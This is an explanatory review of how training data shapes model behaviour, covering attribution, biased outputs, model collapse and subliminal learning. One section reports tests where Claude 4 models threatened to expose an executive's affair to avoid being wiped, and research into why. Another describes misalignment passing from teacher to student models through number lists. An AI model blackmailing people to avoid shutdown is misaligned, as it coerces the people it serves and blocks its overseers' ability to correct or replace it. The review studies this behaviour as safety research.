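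The questions are also far from real use. Choosing between two written options takes one token, and a model that picks the honest option may still act differently in a long task with access to tools. The post-training was simpler than what leading companies do, and its safety examples mostly covered harmful requests from users, not AI systems seeking power.

The good documents may have worked partly because they resembled the test. They covered the same broad dangers as even the held-out questions, such as deception and resistance to shutdown. In a separate trial, the researchers used fiction featuring a kind AI, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion. These stories did much less to reduce misaligned choices. The researchers offer two explanations: much of the text in fiction is plot and scenery, and a small model may not be able to apply lessons from everyday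 scenes to high-stakes decisions.

### Why Claude 4 models blackmailed people in tests

In 2025 Anthropic published tests that put models from several developers in fictional scenarios, where they sometimes resorted to blackmail to avoid a shutdown. In one scenario, a model has the goal of serving American interests and handles a company's email. It learns that an executive named Kyle is about to wipe it and is having an affair. Some models threatened to reveal the affair unless Kyle called off the wipe.

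*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives Anthropic's later account of why its Claude 4 models did this. The researchers considered three explanations. The training meant to make Claude helpful and harmless might have accidentally rewarded such behavior. The behavior might have spread from other training, such as training for skills. Or the safety training might have left a gap, so that in an unfamiliar situation the model fell back on how pretraining had taught it to expect an AI to behave.

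Kutasov and colleagues now think a gap in Claude 4's safety training was largely responsible for its behavior in the test. Nearly all of that training consisted of conversations in which the model could not use tools such as email. In the test, it had to act on its own in what looked like the opening of a dramatic story. They think that it continued the story the way such stories usually go, and that it had most likely learned this pattern from science fiction.

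#### The effect of the name

Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved less when the AI in the scenario was called Claude than when it had a randomly chosen name, although it still misbehaved quite often. Safety training had taught the model how a character called Claude behaves, so a different name may have weakened the connection to that training.

Only the name changed, so the comparison shows that the name made a difference. But the researchers ran it on a test about sabotaging cancer research and did not repeat it for blackmail. The comparison also cannot show where the model's expectations of other AIs came from. They could have come from science fiction, news about AI, or ordinary stories about people who face ruin.

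#### Stories and constitution documents

Kutasov and colleagues also trained a base model further on 14 million tokens of fictional stories about AIs that behave well, then gave it ordinary chat training. A language model wrote the stories to fit Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of the values and character it wants Claude to have. The stories were not specifically about blackmail. The model trained on them misbehaved significantly less in the tests than a comparison model that had only the chat training.

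A larger set, which combined such stories with documents about the constitution, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Both rates come from experimental models, not released versions of Claude. Tice and colleagues got weak results from fiction. The difference could be because Anthropic's models were more capable or because its stories explained the characters' reasons. Kutasov and colleagues don't know which features of the stories matter, and say that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might be enough.

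The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which the model earns rewards for good responses. The comparison model also improved during this stage. Kutasov and colleagues take this as evidence that neither safety training nor other training had caused the blackmail. The result is stronger evidence against a fault in the safety training than against other training as the cause, because the experiment rewarded only harmless behavior. It left out the training for skills, so it cannot rule out skills training as a cause.

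#### Training on the right answer

The researchers also tried to fill the gap directly by training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to misbehave in situations much like those in the tests. The average rate of misbehavior across three tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained its values, the rate fell to about 3%.

A much smaller set of conversations worked equally well. In these, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives careful advice, so the AI has nothing to gain. Because the conversations differ so much from the tests, their success is better evidence that the model had learned something general.

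Training that closely resembles a test can produce a good score without fixing the wider problem. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like those in the blackmail test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations very different from those scenarios, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the newer kinds of training and never blackmailed anyone in the test.

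#### What the account leaves unproved

These experiments show that adding certain text can reduce blackmail, but not that other text caused it, since a remedy can work without reversing the original cause. Good examples might override the tendency whether it came from science fiction or from rewards for finishing tasks by any means.

A direct test would remove stories and articles about dangerous AI from Claude's pretraining data, train the model again, and repeat the blackmail scenario. Kutasov and colleagues did not do this. Tice and colleagues came closest, and their filtered model made fewer misaligned choices, but it was far smaller than Claude and only picked between written options. Their filter also removed most text about AI, whether it portrayed AI as good or bad, so the result does not show that removing the frightening stories alone caused the improvement.

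The gap in safety training is still a plausible explanation, and it fits both the effect of the name and the benefit of more varied training. The claim about science fiction has less support. Both explanations concern where the behavior came from, so neither settles whether a model that blackmails someone has a goal of its own.

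## Tracing a single output to single training examples

The retraining experiments changed thousands or millions of documents at once, but an illustrator who finds a generated picture that resembles her work wants to know whether the model would have produced it without training on hers. Data attribution is the estimation of how much particular training examples contributed to an output. Recent work on image models suggests that often no single example made a difference, which seems to conflict with the evidence that training data causes bias.

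### The ideal test and its cost

To answer the illustrator's question, a researcher would train one model on the whole collection and a second in the same way without her picture, then give both the same prompt and starting noise. For any measurement f of the output, the effect of removing a training item z is

effect of removing z = f(model trained without z) − f(model trained on everything)

Each item requires its own training run, so checking a million pictures would take a million runs. Training each model in the experiment on text about AI took about 20,000 hours of chip time, so a million such runs would take 20 billion hours. Even small checks take a long time. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) used about 5,700 hours of retraining to confirm which sentences had helped small language models learn some points of grammar.

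Chance also affects each training run, so *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) proposes comparing the range of outputs over many runs with and without the training example. An exact test would then require even more computation.

### Influence functions

Influence functions estimate the effect of removing an item without retraining. The technique comes from the statistics of the 1970s, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang adapted it to neural networks in 2017. It calculates how the finished model would shift if one item counted very slightly less, then extends that shift to full removal. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, give the estimate as

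effect of removing z ≈ (1/N) · ∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓ(z)

N is the number of training items, so each item has a weight of 1/N in the average loss. The gradient ∇ℓ(z) gives the rate at which the loss on z changes with each parameter, so it shows which parameters z affected and in which direction. The Hessian, H, describes how sharply the average loss over all the data curves. Where it curves sharply, the other items constrain the parameters more, and multiplying by the inverse H⁻¹ shrinks the estimated shift. ∇f converts the shift in the parameters into a change in the output.

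The collection of 10,000 doctors, 7,000 of them men, makes a small test. The model has one parameter, the probability q of drawing a man, and training sets it to 0.7. The loss on a picture of a man is −log q, so its gradient is −1/0.7, or −1.43. H is 1/0.7 + 1/0.3, or 4.76. The output of interest is q itself, so ∇f is 1. The estimated effect of removing one man is therefore

(1/10,000) × (−1.43 / 4.76) = −0.00003

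which lowers the share of men from 70% to 69.997%. Retraining gives 6,999/9,999, also 69.997%.

In a real network with billions of parameters, H would have billions of rows and columns, so researchers have to approximate it. The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, with the loss curving upward in every direction. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) note in *Under the Influence* that neural networks usually violate these assumptions, and that the standard fixes change what the formula measures.

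#### From 2023 to the present

In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Grosse, Bae and colleagues applied the method to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. The previous largest had 300 million. In one test, they looked for the training text behind an AI assistant's refusal to be shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the top-ranked passages only shared words with the refusal, such as "continue" and "existing". For the largest model, the top-ranked passage came from a science fiction story in which a ship's computer called Hal pleads with the crew to stay.

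That result fits the suspicion that Claude picked up its behavior in the blackmail test from science fiction, but supports it only weakly. Grosse and colleagues could search only a fraction of the training text, and they warn that in neural networks, influence functions poorly match the results of retraining. They also found that influence was spread over many passages.

*LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to a larger model, with 70 billion parameters and 3.8 million training examples. It stores a heavily compressed gradient for each example, so a new query doesn't require processing the examples again. In one comparison on a smaller model, this cut the time for a batch of 1,000 queries from 211 seconds to 7. However, the 3.8 million examples came from fine-tuning, and a pretraining set is vastly larger.

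#### Whether the scores find the right examples

Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether attribution methods give the highest scores to the training examples that taught the model its answer. They chose something a model could learn, such as the rule that makes "the boy hurt himself" correct and "the boy hurt herself" wrong. They then trained one small model on all the text and another on the same text without the sentences that used the rule. If the first model passed a test question and the second failed it, the removed sentences had probably taught the first model the answer, and a good attribution method should rank them near the top.

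In the largest of these models, up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked sentences contained the right pattern for phrases like "there are few cars", but only 30% did for "himself" and similar words. A plain keyword search found the "himself" sentences every time. For facts, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland, the best figure was 35%.

Many of the other sentences were still relevant. "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn when to write "himself". For facts learned from Wikipedia, 66% of the top sentences mentioned only one of the two names involved, such as Paris without France, and 19% mentioned both. An influence score is therefore useful for choosing which training examples to inspect, but a poor basis for paying or blaming anyone. Sindlinger and colleagues warn of unfair compensation and unwarranted blame.

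### Attribution decay in image models

Zheng Dai and David Gifford avoided these estimates by building image models from which they could remove a picture's influence completely. They published the results in *Nature Communications* in August 2026 as *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*. According to *When AI art has no author* (2026), MIT's account of the research, they found that any single training example matters less to an output as the training set grows, which they call attribution decay.

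#### Switching off part of a model

The models are ensembles of smaller diffusion models, each trained on a different part of the data. At each step, every component estimates the noise in the half-formed picture, and the software averages the estimates. To remove a training picture's influence, the researchers switch off every component trained on it and average the estimates from the rest.

This works only if switching off those components doesn't also remove other pictures. In an earlier preprint, *Ablation Based Counterfactuals*, Dai and Gifford (2024) gave each picture a code of zeros and ones, in which the ones mark the components trained on that picture. With four components, a picture with the code 1100 goes to components 1 and 2, and a picture with the code 1010 goes to components 1 and 3. Switching off components 1 and 2 removes the first picture entirely, but component 3 has still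 seen the second. Because every code has the same number of ones, switching off one picture's components never fully removes another picture unless the two share a code. Most of the preprint's ensembles had 22 components, which is enough for 705,432 codes with eleven ones each.

The researchers generate a picture y, then generate it again from the same starting noise with each source s removed in turn. A source can be one training picture, or all the pictures by one artist. The counterfactual radius is the largest change that any of these removals causes:

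R(y) = the maximum over s of distance(y, y without s)

If the radius R is zero, removing any one source leaves the picture unchanged, so no single source was necessary for it. In the preprint, R was zero for 14 of 3,731 generated images of handwritten digits made only of black and white pixels. Color pictures nearly always change a little when a source is removed, so the researchers call a color picture "nearly unattributable" if R is too small for the change to be noticeable.

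#### What the ensembles showed

For the 2026 paper, Dai and Gifford trained 24 ensembles on between 256 and 162,770 images from seven public collections. The average radius shrank as the training set grew, following an inverse power law:

R ≈ C · N^(−a)

C and a are positive constants. If a were 0.5, for example, a hundred times as much data would cut the radius to a tenth. The researchers extended the similar trend in their preprint to 100 million training images and predicted barely visible changes.

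Averaging over many components could itself reduce the influence of each training image, so the researchers also trained 1,282 separate models on small sets of images and found the same decay. It also appeared in models that follow text prompts and with four different measures of similarity. The decay persisted when they removed a constant fraction of the data, so the smaller share removed from larger datasets can't fully explain it.

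*Can AI images be traced back to their sources*, a Kaptur commentary by Paul Melcher, who has long worked in image licensing, adds details about larger removals. The researchers removed all the images of one person at a time in six ensembles, and all the works of one artist in two. With 1,336 artworks in the training set, removing everything by the fifteenth-century painter Robert Campin substantially changed a picture that resembled one of the paintings, but with 50,000 artworks, removing everything by Thomas Jones left a similar test picture almost unchanged.

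#### Why the most similar picture misleads

Dai and Gifford found that the training picture most like a generated picture, though a natural first guess, is almost never its source when the training set has tens of thousands of images. The error rate of choosing the closest match rises toward 100% as the training set grows.

In the preprint, removing the closest match from a large training set tended to change the output no more than removing a random picture. Many outputs may have no single picture responsible for them, so a high error rate doesn't mean that some other picture was responsible.

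#### How far the finding reaches

The largest training set had 162,770 images, while commercial generators learn from around a billion. The trend suggests that attribution should be even harder for them, though this is an extrapolation. But commercial models produce near-copies of training images, at a rate of roughly one in a million according to Kaptur, and these may still be traceable to the originals.

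Some press accounts went further than the evidence. Semafor's *Gen AI outputs are unattributable, study finds* (2026) suggested that a generated image might still resemble a Picasso after all Picasso's work was removed from the training data. That could happen only if the remaining data contained copies, imitations or descriptions of his paintings. Dai made the same point about David Hockney's *A Bigger Splash* in an interview for Yavuz's *‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find* (2026). Removing the original file does not remove parodies of the painting or photographs in which it appears.

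Nobody has yet run this test on large language models, but two findings suggest a similar result. Grosse and colleagues found that influence is spread over many passages. Sindlinger and colleagues removed the sentences they could find that linked the two names in each fact, and a model trained on the remaining Wikipedia text still answered 17.3% of the questions correctly, down from 20.5%. Some of those answers may have been good guesses, and the search may have missed some wordings. Attribution could work better for memorized passages and rare facts, such as a birthday that appears on only one page.

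### One man and 7,000 men

Attribution decay is consistent with the evidence that data causes bias, including the link between word counts in LAION-400M and Stable Diffusion's pictures. In the collection of doctors, removing one man lowers the share of men from 70% to 69.997%, but removing all 7,000 lowers it to zero.

Suppose the starting noise for a single picture acts like a random number between 0 and 1, and the model draws a man whenever the number is below q. Removing one man from the data lowers q from 0.7 to 0.69997, which changes the result only if the number falls between those values. That happens in three pictures out of 100,000. So for nearly every picture of a man, no individual training picture was necessary, although the model would have drawn a woman every time if all 7,000 pictures of men had been removed.

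Many training examples can jointly cause an output that none of them causes alone. In an election won by 4,000 votes, the winner's voters together decided the result, though no single one of them changed it. Similarly, suppose a model always picks the likeliest option, and its training data has 4,000 more images of men than of women. It draws only men until someone removes 4,001 of the images of men, and then it draws only women.

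This also means that researchers can't measure the effect of a large group by adding up the effects of its members.

| Men removed | Actual share of men after retraining | Share predicted by adding up single effects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.997% | 69.997% |
| 1,000 | 66.7% | 67.0% |
| 3,500 | 53.8% | 59.5% |
| 7,000 | 0% | 49.0% |

The sum is accurate for small groups, but it predicts 49% men for a collection that contains none. Each man removed changes the share more than the one before, and the last changes it eleven times as much as the first. Heo and colleagues address this kind of error by adding a term for each pair of items in the group. On six combinations of dataset and model, their estimates followed the results of retraining much better than simple sums did. For diffusion models, *GUDA* estimates the effect of removing a whole group, such as an artistic style, by training the finished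 model a little further instead of retraining from scratch.

The effect of removing a group depends on what its members have in common as well as on its size. Removing 1,000 doctors at random takes out about 700 men and 300 women and leaves the share of men near 70%, while removing 1,000 men lowers it to 66.7%. In the preprint's test with black and white digits, each removal took out a random group of about 316 training images. Similar digits remained in the data, and a few generated digits didn't change at all.

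Dai and Gifford conjecture that such redundancy explains attribution decay. If they are right, deleting near-duplicates from a training set, which developers do partly to prevent memorization, could make outputs easier to trace. An artist with a distinctive style and few imitators might also remain traceable in a larger collection than an artist whose work resembles many others'. Only two ensembles tested artists, too few to tell whether this happens.

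For bias, a group of training examples usually matters more than any single one. Researchers don't need to know which photograph of a male doctor led to a particular picture to show that the surplus of men in the data led to it.

### Creativity and copyright

Gifford suggests that one way to interpret the result is that the models are creative and produce new work instead of copying their training data. The experiments are evidence against copying from a single source, but they don't rule out a picture assembled from features of thousands of artists' work. Output from the one-parameter model of doctors is also unattributable in nearly every case, and it would be odd to call that model creative. Whether unattributable output is a sign of agency is a separate question.

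The legal stakes are more immediate because artists and film studios are suing the makers of image generators. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told MIT that reliable attribution could have shown whether a resemblance came from copying or coincidence. In his view, the paper gives reason to think attribution will fail for the models people care about, so courts will need other ways to assess copying.

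The finding could help AI companies defend themselves. Someone who claims that a work was copied normally has to show that the copier had access to it. Kaptur reports that Dai and Gifford write that an unattributable output can refute access, because the model could have produced it without the work. A company could remove the disputed picture from the training data and show that the output stays the same. Dai told Yavuz it was ironic that "the more infringement you do, the less infringing the output is". But Dai also pointed out that if every artist objected together, removing all their work would leave no model.

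Gifford argues that companies should use the method to guarantee that their outputs don't derive from any one person's work. A company could generate many pictures, measure each one's radius and keep only those below a threshold. Melcher objects that this presents an untraceable model as a compliance achievement. The threshold also wouldn't help artists whose work mattered only in combination with other people's.

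A company may also be liable for copying works to train a model, whatever the model later produces. Yavuz distinguishes this claim from claims about outputs, and attribution decay doesn't affect it. Attribution decay also doesn't affect the argument that training on copyrighted works may infringe even if no output closely resembles any of them, because the outputs can flood the market for similar human work. Geddes (2026), in *The New Art Forgers*, traces this argument to the US Copyright Office and a federal judge, Vince Chhabria.

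American judges disagree about whether competition from AI-generated work counts as harm to authors under copyright law. In June 2025, William Alsup rejected that argument in a case against Anthropic, reasoning that copyright does not protect authors from competition. Two days later, Vince Chhabria wrote that such harm would often decide these cases, but he ruled for Meta because the plaintiffs had not presented enough evidence of it.

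Payment schemes that depend on tracing each output face the same obstacle as the lawsuits. Melcher concludes that developers would have to record what they license and use before training begins, since nobody can recover this from the finished model. Such records could support payments to everyone in a collection, but they could not show whose picture influenced a particular image.

Crediting sources is also hard for text, even when the sources are known. *Barriers to Counterfactual Credit Attribution for Autoregressive Models* examines models that draw on a set of documents supplied while they are in use. It proves that a model can properly credit sources for each next token and still fail to credit them properly for the whole text. Adding credit to an existing model from the outside can require a number of queries that grows exponentially with output length.

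## What biased outputs do to people and to later models

An output can affect people and later models whether or not anyone can trace it to its sources. People look at generated pictures, follow generated advice and publish generated text, and crawlers collect some of that material for training later models. Most of the evidence of the effects on people comes from short online experiments, which can show that an output changed a judgment but not how often this happens in ordinary life.

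### Pictures of managers

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) tested whether AI pictures change who people expect to hold a job. They asked Stable Diffusion for headshots of a financial manager, and 85% of the pictures showed white men. Men of all races make up 44.3% of financial managers in the United States.

The experiment had 100 participants. In each of 100 rounds, a participant saw photographs of six people (a white, an Asian and a Black man, and a white, an Asian and a Black woman) and clicked on the person they thought was most likely to be a financial manager. One group then looked at the AI pictures, three at a time for 1.5 seconds, while a control group looked at abstract patterns. Both groups then repeated the task.

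People who had seen the AI pictures chose white men 38.2% of the time, up from 32.4%. In the control group, the share fell from 28.4% to 27.3%. The two changes differ by about seven percentage points, with a plausible range of one to 13. The standardized effect size (d) is 0.46, which researchers usually call small to medium. Corvi and colleagues require this kind of evidence, about viewers as well as pictures, before they call a portrayal harmful.

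Participants took the second test immediately after seeing the pictures, so the study doesn't show how long the effect lasts. They also knew that the pictures were supposed to show financial managers, and some may have treated them as a hint about the expected answer.

Glickman and Sharot's other experiments help explain why AI might influence people more than other people do. Fifty participants judged whether groups of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy on average. Half of the groups were sadder, but the participants answered "more sad" 53.1% of the time. A classifier trained on their answers did so 65.3% of the time. New participants then judged each group, saw the classifier's answer, and moved on to the next round. Their first answers drifted from 49.9% "more sad" to 61.4% by the last block of rounds. Participants who saw other people's answers instead did not drift.

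The more lopsided answers and the AI label both contributed. When the researchers told participants that the classifier's answers came from a person, the share in the last block reached only 55.3%.

The classifier, which was not a generative model, exaggerated the bias because the human answers were so inconsistent. When the researchers trained it on correct answers with a three-point tilt toward "sad", it learned that tilt, but when they trained it on random answers with the same tilt, it labeled every group sad. The random answers gave it nothing else to learn from, so the most likely label was always the best guess, much as "woman" was for the unclear photographs of cooks in the 2017 study by Zhao and colleagues.

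The effect was smaller in a task with moving dots. Participants estimated what percentage of the dots moved to the right, alongside an algorithm that overstated it by about 25 points. Their estimates shifted by only about two points, though the bias reached about five in a longer version of the task. An accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. The two algorithms influenced participants equally, but participants thought the accurate one had influenced them more.

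### Biased advice and the people who review it

Many employers rely on a person to catch an AI tool's mistakes. In a survey cited in the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), 80% of organizations that used AI hiring tools said they did not reject applicants without human review.

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested this safeguard with 528 people recruited online in the United States. Participants had four minutes to read five résumés for a job and choose three people to interview. Two candidates were white men, two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, and the fifth was clearly unqualified. The other four had résumés of similar quality, with names and student societies that signaled their race. Participants chose once without advice and three times with recommendations that appeared to come from an AI system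 but were set by the researchers.

The table shows the results for well-paid jobs such as construction manager. The last column gives an estimate of how often a participant's three choices included both white men.

| Simulated advice | Share of advice favoring white men | Participants who chose both white men |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.3% |
| Balanced | 50% | 48.8% |
| Moderately favors white men | 73.7% | 75.0% |
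| Moderately favors the other men | 26.3% | 25.0% |
| Recommends only white men | 100% | 90.4% |
| Recommends only the other men | 0% | 9.3% |

Participants followed moderate advice almost exactly and resisted extreme advice only a little. The moderate level is more realistic because Wilson and colleagues based it on how three language models ranked similar résumés. Results for low-paid jobs such as housekeeper were similar but less regular, and some differences between moderate advice and either no advice or balanced advice were not statistically significant.

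To test a remedy, the researchers had some participants take an implicit association test, of the kind common in bias training, before reading the résumés. These participants chose candidates who did not fit the stereotype more often, by about 13 points in some comparisons, but no single comparison was statistically significant. In an exploratory analysis, the researchers found no sign that hiring experience protected participants from the biased advice. Even participants who rated the advice as poor followed it under some conditions.

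The study's design made the advice easy to follow because the serious candidates were equally good, so participants could use a recommendation as a tiebreaker. Participants chose three people to interview, so anyone who accepted advice to interview both white men favored white men overall. A recruiter who has to work with the person hired may read more carefully than the participants did. The researchers discarded 774 of 2,300 trials, 345 because participants picked the unqualified candidate and 429 because of an error in the simulated advice.

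A medical experiment suggests that the effect of biased AI advice depends on its form. For *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (2022), Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues gave 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts descriptions of mental health emergencies and asked whether to send medical help or the police. Without advice, the participants' decisions showed no bias. When a biased system recommended what to do, both groups chose the police more often for Black and Muslim men. But when the system only flagged a risk of violence, without recommending a response, their decisions stayed unbiased.

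In Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, Wilson's team argues that current rules calling for human review fall short. Their experiment supports this claim for cases where people review ready-made recommendations, but the result with flags suggests that review can still work if people have to reach the decision themselves.

### Résumés that a model writes and scores

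Bias can also enter a job application before a recruiter reads it. Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025), in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, had a small version of GPT-4o write nearly 40,000 résumés for 54 occupations. When the prompt gave a woman's name, the applicant was on average 1.6 years younger and had 0.9 years less relevant experience than when it gave a man's name. US census data show no systematic age difference between men and women in the workforce.

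The researchers then had the model score each résumé from 1 to 100. Older applicants tended to score higher, and age helped men more than women. The difference was about 0.04 points per year of age, or about 1.2 points over 30 years. A gap that small would matter mainly when applicants' scores were close. Young women also scored higher than young men. The model had written the résumés it was scoring, so part of the gap could come from differences in what it wrote about each applicant.

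No human judged these résumés. In the paper's experiment with people, 459 American participants used Google's image search instead of AI. Some searched for pictures of an occupation, uploaded one, and estimated the average age of people in that occupation. Compared with a control group's estimates, theirs were 1.75 years lower if they had uploaded a picture of a woman and 0.64 years higher if they had uploaded a picture of a man. The participants chose the pictures themselves, so the difference may partly reflect what they already believed. The result concerns ordinary web images, which image models also learn from.

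*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, 2025) found that language models preferred résumés they had written themselves to résumés of equal quality written by people or other models. In simulated hiring, candidates who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified candidates who wrote their own. If real employers' tools work this way, applicants have a reason to let a model write their résumés.

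### Suggestions while people write

A biased writing assistant can influence the opinions people express, even after they stop using it. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some used an assistant that the researchers had set up to favor one side. It changed the opinions they expressed in their posts and in a survey afterward. Because the researchers chose the slant, the experiment doesn't measure how slanted ordinary assistants are.

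*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2025) tested an assistant without a deliberately added slant. In the study, 118 participants from India and the United States wrote about topics from their own cultures with and without suggestions. The suggestions moved the Indian participants' writing toward Western styles and saved the Americans more effort than they saved the Indians. These results are consistent with the uneven geographic origins of web text, although the experiment did not examine the model's training data.

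### Evidence from real use

None of these experiments measured a decision with real consequences. Evidence from outside the laboratory is harder to interpret, because people choose whether to use AI and many other things change at the same time.

In *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024), Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues analyzed about 280,000 academic talks on YouTube. Words that ChatGPT uses often, such as "delve", became more common in the talks after its release. Some speakers may have been reading from scripts that ChatGPT helped write, so the increase may not reflect a change in their own speech. Using "delve" more often is also harmless compared with a bias against job applicants.

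To measure the effect on hiring, researchers would need an employer to turn on a tool's recommendations for randomly chosen vacancies and turn them off for the rest. Until someone does this, we should not treat the 90% in Wilson and colleagues' experiment as a forecast for real companies.

### How rare cases disappear from later models

When people publish work made with AI, a later model may learn from it. Even if the earlier model was accurate, the later one can miss rare cases.

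In the collection of 10,000 doctors, 20 used wheelchairs, or 0.2%. Suppose a first model learns this share exactly, and a second model trains on 1,000 pictures generated by the first. On average, two of these will show a wheelchair user, but the chance that none will is

(1 − 0.002)^1,000 ≈ 0.135

or about 14%. If that happens, the second model has no examples to learn from, and wheelchair users are also missing from everything it generates for the third. If each model trains only on 1,000 pictures from the one before, the chance that they have disappeared is about 54% after five rounds and 71% after ten.

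In some chains of models, chance instead makes wheelchair users more common. The average share over many chains would stay at 0.2%, but most chains would have none. Common cases are much less likely to disappear. In a sample of 1,000 doctors, chance typically moves a 70% share of men by only about one and a half points.

Sampling settings can enlarge a common skew much faster than chance does, even when each model learns its data perfectly. A temperature of 0.5 squares the odds, so a model that has learned a 70% share of men produces 84.5% men. If the next model learns that share and generates at the same setting, it produces 96.7% men, and the one after that produces 99.9%.

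Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) made the first strong case that this is a general danger, in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They proved for simple mathematical models that training each one only on the previous one's output leads to what they called model collapse. Rare cases disappear first, and eventually the output barely resembles the original data. They also repeatedly trained a small language model on its own text. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a passage about medieval church architecture with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colors.

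### Whether fresh human data prevents collapse

Developers keep at least some of their human data after each model. Wang, Niu and Li (2026), in *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?*, studied this more realistic case. Each round adds new human data and new output from the latest model to a collection that keeps everything from earlier rounds. The next model trains on the whole collection, and nobody has to separate the human data from the rest.

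Wang and colleagues proved that under fairly general conditions, the models still get closer to the real distribution. Leaving out a small correction in one special case, the guarantee is

distance after t rounds ≤ C · t^(−min(p, α))

Here C is a constant, α is the share of each round's new data that is human, and p describes how fast the model would improve with human data alone. The smaller of p and α determines how fast the model improves. Every round must include some new human data so that α stays above zero.

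The guaranteed progress can be very slow, however. If p is 0.5, halving the distance with human data alone takes four times as many rounds. If only 10% of the new data is human, the exponent falls to 0.1, and halving the distance takes 2^10, or 1,024, times as many rounds. The formula gives an upper limit on the distance, so actual progress could be faster, but the researchers' simulations broadly matched the predicted rates.

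They also tested a language model with 125 million parameters for 50 rounds on text from Wikipedia. The variety of its output fell nearly to zero when it received no human text after the start. With 10% human text in each round, the variety persisted and the model kept getting better at predicting text it had not seen. This is encouraging, but the model was tiny by current standards, and the theory does not directly cover training with cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models.

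In one earlier study that Wang and colleagues review, putting a small part of the original data back into each round slowed collapse but did not prevent it. In another, which added new human text each round, language models stayed coherent but their output became less varied.

#### What happens to a bias

Fresh human data does not remove a bias that the data also contains. Wang and colleagues showed that if every round's human data has the same skew, the models approach that skewed distribution. If 70% of the doctors in each new batch were men, the models would end up depicting 70% of doctors as men, whatever the share in the real profession. If the new data gradually becomes more representative, the models can recover, but no faster than the data improves.

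This also means that repeated training does not necessarily make a bias worse. But the proof assumes that the model's output is a faithful sample of what it has learned, and most published output is not. Suppose 10% of the new pictures are human-made and show 70% men, and the rest come from the latest model at a setting that squares the odds of showing a man rather than a woman. The share of men then settles at about 97%. If half of the new pictures are human-made, it settles at about 83%. In this example, human data keeps women from disappearing completely, but the bias is still greatly amplified.

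People also select and edit what they publish, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge could reduce or worsen contamination. An editor who rejects the tenth picture of a male surgeon reduces the skew, while one who picks the most "typical" surgeon increases it. Much new text is drafted by a model and then revised by a person, so the share of human data is becoming hard to define.

Developers also add model outputs to their training data on purpose, as OpenAI reported doing for GPT-6 Astra. They can check these outputs first. Wang and colleagues cite research in which good enough checking reduced model collapse, although checking can only remove the problems it detects.

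### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A model can pick up a trait from data that never mentions it. Cloud, Le and colleagues named this effect in *Subliminal Learning* (July 2025; later version in *Nature*, April 2026). In their experiments, a "teacher" model generates data and a "student" model trains on it.

The main experiment in the *Nature* version of *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4.1 nano as the teacher, with a system prompt telling it to love owls. The teacher continued lists of numbers, and the researchers discarded any response that contained anything except digits, spaces and basic punctuation. They then trained a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining responses. The copy named the owl as its favorite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the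 time afterward. Training on numbers from a teacher without the owl prompt did not have this effect.

More worrying traits also passed from teacher to student. The researchers trained a GPT-4.1 teacher on insecure computer code, which is known to make models misbehave in other ways too. They then removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from the number lists it generated. A student trained on these lists still gave misaligned answers to neutral questions almost 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for students of well-behaved teachers. Training on worked solutions to school mathematics problems led to misaligned answers about 8% of the time, even after the researchers had removed wrong solutions and anything that looked misaligned.

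#### Why a shared starting point matters

The effect was reliable only when the teacher and student started from the same model or from models that behave very similarly. GPT-4.1 nano and Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from another company, did not reliably pass preferences to each other. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did, and an OpenAI developer has reportedly said that those two share a starting point. These results suggest that the numbers contained no hidden reference to owls, since any capable model should have been able to pick one up. Showing GPT-4.1 nano the numbers in a prompt, without training it on them, also had no effect.

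Cloud and colleagues give a mathematical explanation, which is easiest to follow for a simple measure of error. Suppose that teaching the owl preference shifts the teacher's parameters by a small amount Δ. Let J be the table of rates at which each parameter changes the model's outputs on some unrelated task. The teacher's outputs on that task then change by about J · Δ. A student with the same starting parameters that takes one small training step toward those outputs moves in the direction

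Jᵀ · J · Δ

where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. Multiplying this direction by the teacher's own shift gives |J · Δ|², which can never be negative. The student therefore moves partly in the teacher's direction, or at worst sideways to it, and never away from it. If a change that makes "owl" likelier also makes 7 slightly likelier, then learning to write more 7s can bring back some of the liking for owls. In a model with different starting parameters, the link between 7s and owls may not exist.

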